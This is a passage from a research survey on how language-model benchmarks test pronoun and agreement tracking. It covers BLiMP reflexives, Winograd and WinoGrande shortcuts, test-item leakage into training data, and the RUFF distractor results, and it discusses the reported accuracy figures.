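| The author that the security guard likes injured himself | singular | singular | 82% |
| The authors that the security guards like injured themselves | plural | plural | 93% |
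| The authors that the security guard likes injured themselves | plural | singular | 33% |
| The author that the security guards like injured himself | singular | plural | 10% |

The model mostly made the reflexive agree with the nearer noun, so it was usually right when the two nouns matched and usually wrong when they didn't. Verbs showed the same pattern. The model preferred the correct *smiles* only 8% of the time after "The author next to the security guards", but 85% of the time with the singular "guard".

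Marvin and Linzen's word-counting baseline, a 5-gram model, predicts each word from only the previous four. It scored 50% on every type of reflexive, including those across a relative clause, where the LSTM scored only five points higher even though the two models behaved quite differently. Here, the accuracy for each combination of nouns is much more useful than the average.

BERT did better on these reflexives. In Goldberg's adapted version of the test, the smaller BERT scored 94% on simple reflexives and 80% across a relative clause. Goldberg didn't split the 80% figure by noun number, so the nearer noun could still have caused many errors.

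### A near-perfect score with only one noun

BLiMP's minimal pairs cover a much wider range of grammar. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2020), in *BLiMP*, generated 1,000 pairs for each of 67 sets. Two of the sets test whether a reflexive agrees with its antecedent, and together they make up the category "anaphor agreement". The 2023 version of the paper gives these scores for the category:

| | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
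|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 47.9% | 91.7% | 99.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-2's high score here is weak evidence that it tracks antecedents. In the published examples, "Katherine can't help herself" and "Many teenagers were helping themselves", only one noun comes before the reflexive. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) reports that this is true of the whole category. A model can therefore make the reflexive agree with either the first noun or the last and still be right, as in the texts with only one technician.

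GPT-2's score of 99.3% shows that the model has learned that Katherine is usually a woman's name and that *teenagers* is plural, and that it can use this information to choose a reflexive a few words later. Always choosing the most common reflexive would not give such a high score. But the score doesn't show that GPT-2 would match the reflexive to the right noun if the sentence had two to choose from.

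Warstadt and colleagues take the 5-gram model's low scores across BLiMP as a sign that local word statistics alone are probably not enough to solve the test. On anaphor agreement, a simpler explanation is that the model had rarely or never seen the exact sequence of words. "Katherine can't help herself" is short enough for a 5-gram model, but a model that only counts sequences can't apply what it has learned about *Mary* to *Katherine*. To beat it, a model must generalise about names and nouns, but it needn't use sentence structure.

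Some of the gender items may be even easier than they look. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tried the rule "choose the sentence that does not contain *itself*" and got 73.9% on the gender set. The rule can help only when *itself* is one of the options. If it scores 50% on the rest, *itself* must be the wrong option in nearly half of the set. Those pairs test whether the model links a name like Katherine to a person rather than a thing, which is easier than linking it to a gender.

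### Reflexives with two candidates

BLiMP also has seven sets on binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun or reflexive can refer to. Some of these sets do have a competing noun. In the table, words in brackets make the sentence unacceptable. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote for each set. All figures are percentages.

| Sentence | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People | Hand-written rule |
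|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara thinks that she (herself) sounded like Wayne | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself) | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| Stacy imagines herself praising (praises) this actress | 49 | 87 | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Mark imagines Erin might admire herself (himself) | 56 | 68 | 78 | 75 | 58 |
| Nancy could say every guy hides himself (names swapped) | 52 | 55 | 75 | 83 | 50 |
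| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves (herself) | 58 | 59 | 74 | 86 | 71 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 40 | 46 | 47 | 78 | 74 |

GPT-2 scores at least 95% on the first three sets, and so does a rule based only on sentence length. The rule is to choose the shorter sentence in the first two sets, since *him* is shorter than *himself*, and the longer one in the third. GPT-2's scores on the other four sets range from 47% to 78%. The average for the whole category, 80.9%, combines these two groups.

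The sentences about Mark and about the actresses are most useful as a pair, because the right antecedent is the nearer noun (*Erin*) in the first and the farther noun (*actresses*) in the second. If all the pairs in the two sets follow these examples, a model that always matched the nearest noun would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, and a model that always matched the first noun would do the reverse. GPT-2 scored 78% and 74%, so it followed neither rule consistently. These scores are better evidence of tracking than 99.3% on sentences with one noun, even though they are much lower.

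Two of BLiMP's six agreement sets have attractors. GPT-2 scored 80% on one ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") and 66% on the other ("Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer"), compared with 91% to 97% on the four sets without attractors. The 5-gram model scored 24% and 22% on the two attractor sets because it usually made the verb agree with the nearer noun. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the subject is the first noun in all six sets, so a model could get every item right by always making the verb agree with the first noun. That strategy fails on some of Marvin and Linzen's templates, which produce sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the verb agrees with the second noun. Their LSTM scored 99% on those sentences.

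### How much a simple rule proves

Across all 67 BLiMP sets, the hand-written rules averaged 84.35%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-2, and scored 100% on 14 sets. The rules do not encode any general grammar. One counts the words ending in *s* and picks the sentence with an even count, which scores 80.1% on number agreement in reflexives. It works because "Many teenagers were helping themselves" has two such words, while the version with *herself* has one.

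The comparison with GPT-2 is unfair because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could study each set before writing a rule for it. They don't claim that language models use rules like these. A high score for a rule shows only that the set can't distinguish a model that has learned the grammar from one that follows the rule. How much this matters depends on whether a model could plausibly have learned the rule. A model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn that the shorter of two sentences is grammatical. It is much more likely to learn that verbs agree with the first noun, since that rule often gives the correct verb form in English.

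Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they trained the baseline on the same text as the model. BabyBERTa, a small relative of BERT trained on transcripts of speech to children, averaged 60.7% on BLiMP, while the 5-gram baseline averaged 50.7%. On Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary, BabyBERTa scored 78.9%, the 5-gram model 63.4% and a set of hand-written rules 94.0%. BabyBERTa had therefore learned more than short word sequences, but its Zorro score is much weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it seems.

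One recommendation is to add sentences that linguists wrote by hand for journals and textbooks, which are more varied and plausible than template sentences. On 2,391 pairs of this kind, a model that counts three-word sequences, with its scores corrected for word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa. All the models were further below human accuracy on these pairs than on BLiMP.

### Newer models and invented words

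English agreement tests have become too easy to show differences between recent models. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They used a program to change the verb's number, person or gender in real sentences from grammatically annotated collections. The test covers verbs and participles but not reflexives.

The test set has at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement, and unusual sentences were more likely to be chosen. If one combination of features, such as a particular distance and an attractor, is a tenth as common as another, a sentence with that combination is ten times as likely to be drawn. This makes the share of hard items, h in the earlier formula, much higher than in ordinary text.

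The largest models from each family scored between 96.0% and 99.5% on the English part of MultiBLiMP. A model with only 125 million parameters, trained on English alone, scored 96.4%. Llama 3 scored 99.4% with 8 billion parameters and 99.0% with 70 billion, so the test can hardly rank models on English. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" because small single-language models like the 125-million-parameter one average 95.8% across European languages. The test is more informative for languages with little text online, on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 81.1%.

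Attractors still affect these models. Jumelet and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred the correct sentence, using the difference in log-probability between the correct and incorrect sentences. Attractors reduced this preference, and intervening nouns with the same number as the subject increased it. The distance between subject and verb did not reduce it, which agrees with the 2016 finding. A model can thus be right on nearly every English pair even though the wrong noun still influences it, and accuracy alone would not show this.

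Accuracy also depends on which nouns a test uses. Marvin and Linzen used only ten nouns for people as main subjects. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested hundreds of nouns in ten agreement and reflexive templates, with 500 sampled sentences for each noun and template. Nouns that a model handled well in one template tended to be handled well in others, and often by other models too. How common a noun was explained no more than 0.1% of the variation. A test with ten nouns could therefore overstate or understate a model's accuracy, and choosing common nouns wouldn't prevent this.

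Invented nouns can help show whether a model has learned a general rule. Warstadt and colleagues note that a high agreement score might depend on what a model has learned about particular words, and they suggest made-up words as a further test. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on small models that they trained from scratch. They inserted sentences containing an invented word, such as "<wug> is painting herself", into 16 million words of Wikipedia. They then tested whether the model preferred "<wug> has devoted herself" to the same sentence with *himself*.

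The models learned from sentences identical to the test sentences, but for some types of grammar they failed to learn even from up to 100 sentences with the same structure and different words. Sentences with a different structure, such as "<wug> judges her work", rarely helped. In a closer study of gender agreement, training sentences with competing nouns or longer distances helped at first, but adding more eventually stopped helping. These models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may learn more easily. The method would still be a good addition to BLiMP's reflexive items, because a model can learn the gender of an invented name only from the text.

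### When a model scores higher than people

GPT-2 scored 99.3% on anaphor agreement, higher than the human score of 97.5%, but the two figures come from very different samples. GPT-2 judged all 2,000 pairs. Warstadt and colleagues showed people only five pairs from each of the two sets and collected about 20 judgments on each pair, so the human figure comes from roughly 200 judgments, about five of which were wrong. Careless clicks could account for all five errors, as the participants were online workers paid $0.25 for every five judgments.

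The human score also depends on how researchers combine participants' answers. Across all of BLiMP, individual people agreed with the answer key 88.6% of the time, and the majority choice agreed with it 96.4% of the time. The published tables use the lower figure. A model that scores 90% would beat the average participant but not the majority vote. The individual figure reflects how often one person makes a mistake or disagrees with the key, so the majority figure is a better guide to whether the key is right.

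Some answers that disagree with the answer key are reasonable. BLiMP relies on names having a stereotypical gender, and its key marks "Mary hugged himself" and "Mary hugged themselves" as unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they also had to follow mainstream American and British grammar, which differs from some dialects. A participant who knows a man with a typically female name might choose *himself*. On items like these, a model can outscore people by following the stereotype more consistently. That behavior would be a fault in a test of whether the model uses the pronouns a text has given someone.

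In Marvin and Linzen's results, an LSTM outscored people on one type of verb, probably because of a weakness in the model. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the verb *love* agrees with the nearer noun, *parents*. The LSTM chose the right form of such verbs 84% of the time and people 78%. People seemed to confuse *parents* with the main subject, *farmer*. The LSTM was more affected by nearby nouns, and here the nearby noun was the right one. On the later verb, *swims*, which agrees with the farther noun, the LSTM scored 50% and people 85%.

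Comparing models with people is therefore more useful when it includes which items each gets wrong. Warstadt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-2's accuracy and people's across the 67 BLiMP sets. The LSTM and another neural model, Transformer-XL, had a correlation of 0.90 with each other but only about 0.5 with people. Both were trained on Wikipedia, which may be why their results were similar.

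## Finding shortcuts and leaked items in Winograd-style tests

Attractors can expose a model that follows the nearest noun. Winograd schemas are a stricter test because they are meant to contain no grammatical clues. The original pair, from 1972, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with *advocated* in place of *feared*.

In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out its conditions. The two sentences, or twins, may differ in only one or two words, and both must sound natural. The conditions rule out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant, and "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because *racecar*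 and *fast* often occur together. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original set, produced about three schemas an hour.

Twin sentences protect against shortcuts in a way that single sentences don't. Any clue outside the changed word favours the same candidate in both twins, so it gives the wrong answer for one of them. A model that always chooses the nearer noun therefore scores exactly 50%.

### From guessing to 90% in three years

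In a 2016 contest with 60 pronoun questions taken from published texts, the best of six systems scored 58%. On the original Winograd set of 273 items, the best score reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Most measurements of human accuracy on these items lie between 92% and 98%.

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge, declared it defeated, meaning that models had passed it without showing the common sense it was supposed to measure. They accept that language models are very good at these pronoun questions, but think it was a mistake to assume that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to find the antecedent.

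Models may have gotten these scores on pronoun tests by using the whole sentence or by exploiting clues in the items. Researchers have developed several checks for such shortcuts, and each can catch some that the others miss.

### Association with one candidate

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair, Emami and colleagues looked for items that word association could solve. They showed three annotators only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun. In one item, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the speaker has "to get it repaired". People repair roofs far more often than trees, so the clause alone suggests the answer. All three annotators saw such an association in 37 of the 273 items (13.5%).

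The largest GPT-2 model tested, with 774 million parameters, got 91.9% of these 37 associative items right and 65.7% of the other 236. Because there are so few associative items, removing them would lower the model's overall score only from 69.2% to 65.7%.

Abdou and colleagues measured association with a formula instead of annotators. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

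PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

A baseline chose whichever candidate had the higher average pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the changed words, using counts from BERT's training text. It scored 54.4% on 285 items, where guessing would score about 50%, so simple word association solves little of the set.

However, counts of single words can miss longer patterns. Kocijan and colleagues describe an item in which Joe has sold his house, bought another and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". They found that Google reported 481,000 results for the phrase about moving out of an old house and two for the same phrase about a new house. A language model could learn such a pattern without working out which house *it* refers to.

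### Swapping the two candidates

A model may also pick the same candidate regardless of the rest of the sentence, perhaps because that name is more common. Trichelair and colleagues tested for this by swapping the candidates wherever the sentence still made sense, which gave 131 swapped items. In one item, Emma didn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", and the first "she" refers to Emma. After the swap, Janie has the ball and the answer changes to Janie.

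They reported accuracy before and after the swap, and how often the chosen name changed, as it always should. The chosen name changes if the model is right both times or wrong both times, so these figures also determine how often it was right both times:

right both times = (right before + right after + name changed − 1) / 2

The last column of the table comes from this formula. Guessing would give 25% there. All figures are percentages.

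| System | Right before swap | Right after swap | Name changed | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small language model | 55.0 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 32.8 |
| Fourteen small models combined | 63.4 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters, whole sentence scored | 54.2 | 54.2 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, whole sentence scored | 62.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, only later words scored | 67.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 46.6 |

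Combining fourteen models raised accuracy on the original items by eight points but did not increase the share of items answered correctly both before and after the names were swapped. The smaller GPT-2 had the same accuracy before and after the swap, but it chose the same name both times in 73% of cases.

The last two rows show the same model scored in two ways. Both methods replace the pronoun with each name in turn. One compares the probabilities of the whole sentences, including the name. The other, called partial scoring, compares only the probabilities of the words after the name, so a common name gets no direct advantage. Switching to partial scoring raised the share answered correctly both times from 31.3% to 46.6%, so some of the apparent bias towards particular names came from the scoring.

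A system can also change its answer every time the candidates' names are swapped and still be wrong on many items. Trichelair and colleagues report results for a rule-based system that searches the web for evidence and ignores the candidates' names. This design makes it consistent except on items where it finds no evidence and has to guess, but its expected accuracy on the full set was only 57%.

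Abdou and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewrote items without changing the right antecedent. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.8% on the original items to an average of 64.3% on the rewritten ones, but its choice of antecedent changed in about 21% of cases. Many changes were from wrong to right, which partly offset the changes from right to wrong. Switching the characters' gender had the largest effect, changing RoBERTa's choice in 39% of cases. After further training on WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar items, RoBERTa changed its choice in less than 3% of gender switches and about 5% of cases overall, compared with 6% for people.

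### Hiding part of the sentence

If a model can answer without information that a person would need, the items must contain some other clue. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested for such clues in *Back to Square One*, using a RoBERTa model they had trained on WinoGrande. The model scored each candidate separately with the text and chose the one with the higher score.

They tested the model on two incomplete versions of each sentence. The first removed the candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large" for the trophy example. The second kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still received *trophy* and *suitcase* as options, but neither version should allow better than chance accuracy. The table gives the results in percent. A pair counts as right only if the model gets both twins right, so guessing gives 25% by pair.

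| Items | Text shown | Right by item | Right by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd set | Full | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| | Candidates removed | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| | Pronoun's part only | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Original set without associative items | Full | 89.5 | 79.1 |
| | Candidates removed | 58.1 | 34.4 |
| | Pronoun's part only | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| WinoGrande | Full | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| | Candidates removed | 53.1 | 31.1 |
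| | Pronoun's part only | 53.1 | 22.3 |

The original set clearly contains clues that remain in the damaged items, and removing the items that annotators marked as associative eliminates only some of those clues. WinoGrande has fewer. Its score of 31.1% is only just above chance, because it comes from at most 284 pairs and has a margin of error of about five points.

These baselines show that a shortcut exists, but not how often the model uses it when it has the full text. Elazar and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with a different objective. Both versions had an item score of 89.7% on the full original set, but with the candidates removed, the new version's pair score was 29.8%, compared with 40.4% for the first. Two models with the same accuracy on a test can therefore differ in how well they exploit its clues. A low partial-input score from one model also doesn't guarantee that another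 will score low.

Abdou and colleagues hid only the word that differs between twins, making them identical. An unbiased model should then choose each candidate about equally often. BERT chose the second candidate more often, by 25 to 30 percentage points, even when the candidates had swapped places. In rewrites that used the passive voice, it chose the first more often. The researchers suggest that BERT tends to choose nouns in the object position. This tendency could raise its score on a test without twins, but not on complete pairs.

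### Scoring twins together

The standard score counts twins as separate items, so a model can get credit for one of them without using the word that differs between them. Elazar and colleagues recommend giving a group of related items the score of its worst member, which means a model gets credit for a pair of twins only if it answers both correctly.

Let a be the accuracy by item, p the accuracy by pair, and s the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Then

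p = a − s/2

In Porada and Cheung's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B answered 82% of the items in the original set correctly. With that accuracy, the pair score, which is the share of pairs with both items correct, could be anywhere from 64% to 82%. It would be 64% if every error were in a different pair, since 36% of the pairs would then contain an error, and 82% if the model always got both items in a pair wrong together.

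| What the model does | Right by item | Right by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the changed word | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Solves 64% of pairs and ignores the changed word in the rest | 82% | 64% |
| Solves 64% of pairs and guesses in the rest | 82% | 73% |
| Solves 82% of pairs and gets both twins wrong in the rest | 82% | 82% |

In Elazar and colleagues' results for the original set, accuracy was 89.7% by item, or 28 errors in 272 sentences, and 79.4% by pair, or 28 failures in 136 pairs. Each failed pair therefore contained exactly one error, which means the model chose the same candidate for both sentences. This is only weak evidence that the model neglected the changed word, because if the 28 errors had been spread at random, only one or two pairs would have contained two.

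On WinoGrande, the same model got both twins right in 166 pairs, one right in 74 and neither right in 44. In those 44 pairs, the model changed its answer when the word changed, so ignoring the word can't explain its errors. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of them.

Pair scores were much lower for models without extra training on such items. To test these models, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct antecedent and hid the word that differs between the twins. For example, the model had to choose between *large* and *small* to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too". BERT-large scored 55.6% by item on WinoGrande, slightly better than guessing, but only 12.5% by pair, half the chance level. It tended to choose the same word for both twins. The best of the six models, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 20.8% by pair on WinoGrande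 and 57.6% on the original set.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned most of what they needed from the extra training rather than from ordinary text. All six models date from before 2021 and fill each gap using the words on both sides of it. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis does not cover later systems that do well without such training.

### What WinoGrande's filter removes

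Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts automatically in *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid crowdworkers to write pairs of near-identical sentences, each 15 to 30 words long, around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers kept 53,000 after discarding those that were ambiguous or could be answered from the words around the pronoun alone.

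They then ran a filter called AfLite:

1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, use it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector (a list of numbers), and discard the 6,000.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of the vectors, to predict whether the first or second option is right. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the questions it hasn't seen.
3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that are right, and remove up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions with a share of at least 75%.
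4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The final set has 12,282 questions. In one of the removed pairs, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, "because he was very weak" in one sentence and "strong" in the other. A model can answer both correctly by matching the negative word with the less capable person and the positive word with the more capable one. The pattern doesn't depend on particular words, and a filter based on word counts left most such patterns in place.

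On the filtered test items, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. Models trained on only the words around the blank scored 50% to 52%, so the filter and the earlier checks had removed most of the clues in those words.

AfLite can detect only patterns that a linear classifier can find in the vectors of one 2019 model, RoBERTa. Vectors from another model may reveal other patterns. AfLite also cannot distinguish questions that RoBERTa answers through a shortcut from those it solves properly, so it removes easy questions of both kinds. This makes the set harder, but the added difficulty is partly specific to RoBERTa. By 2021 another system had reached about 91% on the set.

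The filter doesn't repair faulty questions either. Kocijan and colleagues found items that a model can solve by word association. In one, a man has anxiety, another has bipolar disorder, and the question is which had "terrible nerves". Another faulty item describes the tables as round and the tablecloths as square, and the question is which were square.

AfLite also often removes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. A model that always prefers the same candidate gets half the questions in complete pairs wrong, but it can do better on questions without twins. Elazar and colleagues' version of RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all 1,267 development questions but 71.5% on the 568 with twins, which implies about 84% on those without. They suspect that the questions without twins contain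 more clues. Testers who want pair scores should use only the complete pairs.

### Paraphrased items

*WinoWhat* tested whether models still answer WinoGrande's development questions correctly after rewording. The researchers had five language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, then chose the best version of each by hand and corrected 433 of the chosen versions. They dropped 82 faulty originals. In a sample of 100 paraphrases, all three annotators accepted 85.

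All eighteen models tested scored lower on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, Gemma 2 27B from 66% to 56%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. The ten models in these three families dropped by about nine points on average.

The scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original questions, the researchers used partial scoring, which compares the probabilities of the words after the blank. In the paraphrases no words follow the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which favors common or short options. In Trichelair and colleagues' experiments, including the option's own probability lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the original Winograd set by about five or six points without any rewording. Those experiments used different models and items, but the scoring change could explain a large part of the nine-point drop.

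The researchers acknowledge that the scoring may explain the drop, though they consider the new method a better measure of whether a model can find the antecedent. A tester could separate the effects of scoring and rewording by keeping the blank in the middle of the paraphrase and using partial scoring for both versions. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on reworded items.

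### Test items in the training data

A model may also score well because it has seen the items before. Elazar and colleagues noticed that their model solved both versions of the trophy sentence even when they removed the candidates, or kept only the last part of the sentence. They found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in the February 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that RoBERTa's developers reportedly used for training.

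Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the original Winograd test items may be in the training text of Llama and other language models. *WinoWhat* cites a higher figure, 58.2%, for RedPajama, an open training collection, and around 30% for others such as The Pile.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share L of the items leaked and the model gets all of them right from memory, its accuracy on the rest is

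(a − L) / (1 − L)

If a model scores 82% overall and 30% of the items leaked, its accuracy on the rest is 74%, assuming it answers every leaked item correctly. Memory alone could not explain the overall score, since guessing on the remaining items would give only 65%. If 58.2% of the items leaked, accuracy on the rest would be 57%, not far above guessing.

These are worst cases, because a model doesn't necessarily retain everything in its training text. A test sentence on a web page also doesn't include the answer unless the page explains it. Abdou and colleagues note that XLNet's training data came from Common Crawl, which includes an online copy of the original set, but XLNet scored only 64.6%. RoBERTa scored 69.8% under the same conditions.

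For a more direct comparison, *WinoWhat* paraphrased 100 items from the original Winograd set, much of which is in training collections, and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. Across the same ten models, average accuracy fell by about 24 points on the Winograd items (82% to 58%) and about nine points on the WinoGrande items (68% to 59%). The scoring changed in the same way for both sets, so it is unlikely to explain all of the gap between the two drops. Leakage is a plausible explanation, but the sets also differ in their writers and style, and the samples are small.

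Leakage can't explain the drop on the WinoGrande development questions. The researchers found none of those questions in The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, but the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. They found 22 of the questions in RedPajama, all quoted in academic papers. The first Llama models did not do significantly better on these than on the others, though 22 items are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

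Searching training data for exact copies of a test item misses translations, rewordings and discussions of it, and outsiders can't search data that a company keeps private. Items can also leak when researchers train a model further before testing it. Kocijan and colleagues report that DPR, a dataset often used for this further training, contains six items nearly identical to items in the original Winograd set.

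Pair scoring doesn't protect against leaks, because a web page that lists a schema usually includes both sentences in the pair. Swapping names and paraphrasing help more, since a remembered answer may no longer fit. The best protection is to write new pairs and not publish them. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 that remain unpublished.

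## Adding a second person to the text

An item that mentions only one person is a weak test of tracking, even if it is newly written and no model can have memorised it. A model that repeats the last pronoun it read gets every such item right. If a sentence about a second person with a different pronoun is added just before the one with the blank, that model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A model that tracks the antecedent should score the same as before.

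### How RUFF brings in the second person

Gautam and colleagues built RUFF to measure how much models' accuracy drops when a text mentions a second person. It pairs each of 60 occupations with a second person, such as an accountant with a taxpayer or a janitor with a child. Each text starts with an introduction that gives the worker's pronoun and ends with a sentence containing a blank. Up to five distractor sentences about the other person come in between. The first distractor names that person, as in "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." Any later ones use only the pronoun, as in "Their sleep had been fitful."

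The introductions and distractors describe hunger, tiredness and moods, so they suit any occupation. If the introduction is cheerful, the distractors are gloomy, and vice versa. Several gloomy distractors in a row therefore read as a connected account of the taxpayer's bad day. The researchers did not write the distractors to be misleading.

The 180 final sentences, ten introductions and four pronoun sets give 7,200 texts with no distractor. The first distractor can follow any of four templates and use any of the three remaining sets, which gives 7,200 × 4 × 3 = 86,400 texts. With five distractors, there are 2,073,600 texts.

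RUFF is easier than it has to be because the introduction always contains the pronoun in the grammatical form that the blank needs. If the answer is *her*, then *her* has already appeared in the text and the model can copy it. This design let the researchers count repetitions. They suggest a further test in which the introduction has one form, such as *she*, and the blank needs another.

### Accuracy with one to five distractors

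The study covered 37 models from nine families, ranging from 11 million to 70 billion parameters. Nine models, including BERT and RoBERTa, process text in both directions, and 20 models from the OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families process it from left to right. The researchers scored these 29 by forced choice, comparing the probabilities of whole texts. The other eight were chat models, which answered prompts.

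With no distractor, every model evaluated by forced choice scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best, MosaicBERT, reached 95%. A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Distractors hardly affected people's accuracy, which was 99.8% across texts divided evenly among those with zero to five distractors.

Left-to-right models became less accurate with each added distractor, and Llama-2-70B fell to 37% with five. Models that read in both directions were least accurate with one distractor, then partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT, with only 137 million parameters, scored 87% with five. Models that read in both directions were also more accurate for their size when the text had no distractor. The smaller RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, scored 86%, compared with 55% for an OPT model of the same size and 83% for one more than 500 times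 larger.

Gautam and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap, but tested neither. A model that reads in both directions may connect the two mentions of the accountant more closely, and training on next-word prediction may make a model rely more on recent words. The different scoring methods for the two groups could also account for part of the gap.

The chat models declined in much the same way. The researchers also asked the strongest of them, Flan-T5-XXL, to reason step by step, which lowered its accuracy. The model often put an answer straight into its "reasoning" and then gave a different final answer.

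### Sorting the wrong answers

A distractor could cause errors in two ways. The model might use the wrong person's pronoun, or the extra text might make it fall back on the pronoun it would have guessed without context. To distinguish these errors, Gautam and colleagues first recorded each model's answer to the final sentence alone. They then sorted the errors on the full texts into three groups.

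Suppose the accountant goes by *her*, the taxpayer goes by *their*, and the model fills the blank with *his* when it reads only the last sentence. When the model reads the full text, answering *their* is a distraction error, *his* is a bias error, and *xyr* counts as "other". If the taxpayer went by *his*, a wrong *his* could be either distraction or bias, so the researchers left such cases out. Of the errors they could sort, 74% to 93% were distraction or bias, depending on the model and the number of distractors.

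With four pronouns, each item has three wrong answers, and at most two of them count as distraction or bias. If a model picked its wrong answers at random, up to 67% of its errors would count as one or the other, so a figure of 74% is not very far above chance. The share of distraction errors alone is more informative. It would be 33% if errors were random, but for left-to-right models it rose with each added distractor and levelled off just below 85%.

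These models also made more errors as distractors accumulated, so the wrong person's pronoun can become more common than the right one. At 37% accuracy, if distraction caused 80% of the errors, about half the answers would give the accountant the taxpayer's pronoun.

In the models that read text in both directions, the share of errors caused by distraction fell as distractors were added after the first. Accuracy also rose, so these models must have made fewer distraction errors in total. A larger share of their remaining errors came from bias, which was BERT-large's most common type of error once a text had two distractors. Larger models were generally more prone to distraction and smaller ones to bias, but the two BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

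### Ten newer models

Trinley and colleagues also tested their ten models, from 2024 and 2025, on RUFF texts with one distractor, again without *xe*. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show accuracy with no distractor before the arrow and with one distractor after it.

| Model | No distractor | One distractor | Subject forms (*he*) | Object forms (*him*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
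| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 66.7 → 47.9 | 95.9 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4 | 48.8 | 95.0 → 67.9 | 84.1 → 31.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4 | 42.8 | 45.6 → 40.8 | 55.3 → 42.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 70.0 → 49.6 | 72.4 → 42.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4 | 63.6 | 83.9 → 76.3 | 62.9 → 53.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4 | 51.6 | 76.7 → 64.2 | 91.8 → 38.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 97.2 → 95.8 | 85.9 → 69.2 |
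| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2 | 74.2 | 99.4 → 100 | 83.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 43.2 | 49.4 → 40.4 | 62.4 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2 | 82.0 | 97.8 → 100 | 92.9 → 69.6 |

The average drop is 20.5 points, smaller than the 34 points in the 2024 study, but the models, prompts and pronouns all differ between the two studies. Choosing at random between the two pronouns in the text would score 50%. With a distractor, six of the ten models score below that or within two points of it, including Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 90.4% without one. Larger models did not reliably do better with a distractor. The larger Llama scored slightly below the smaller one, and Gemma-2-27B scored below Gemma-2-9B.

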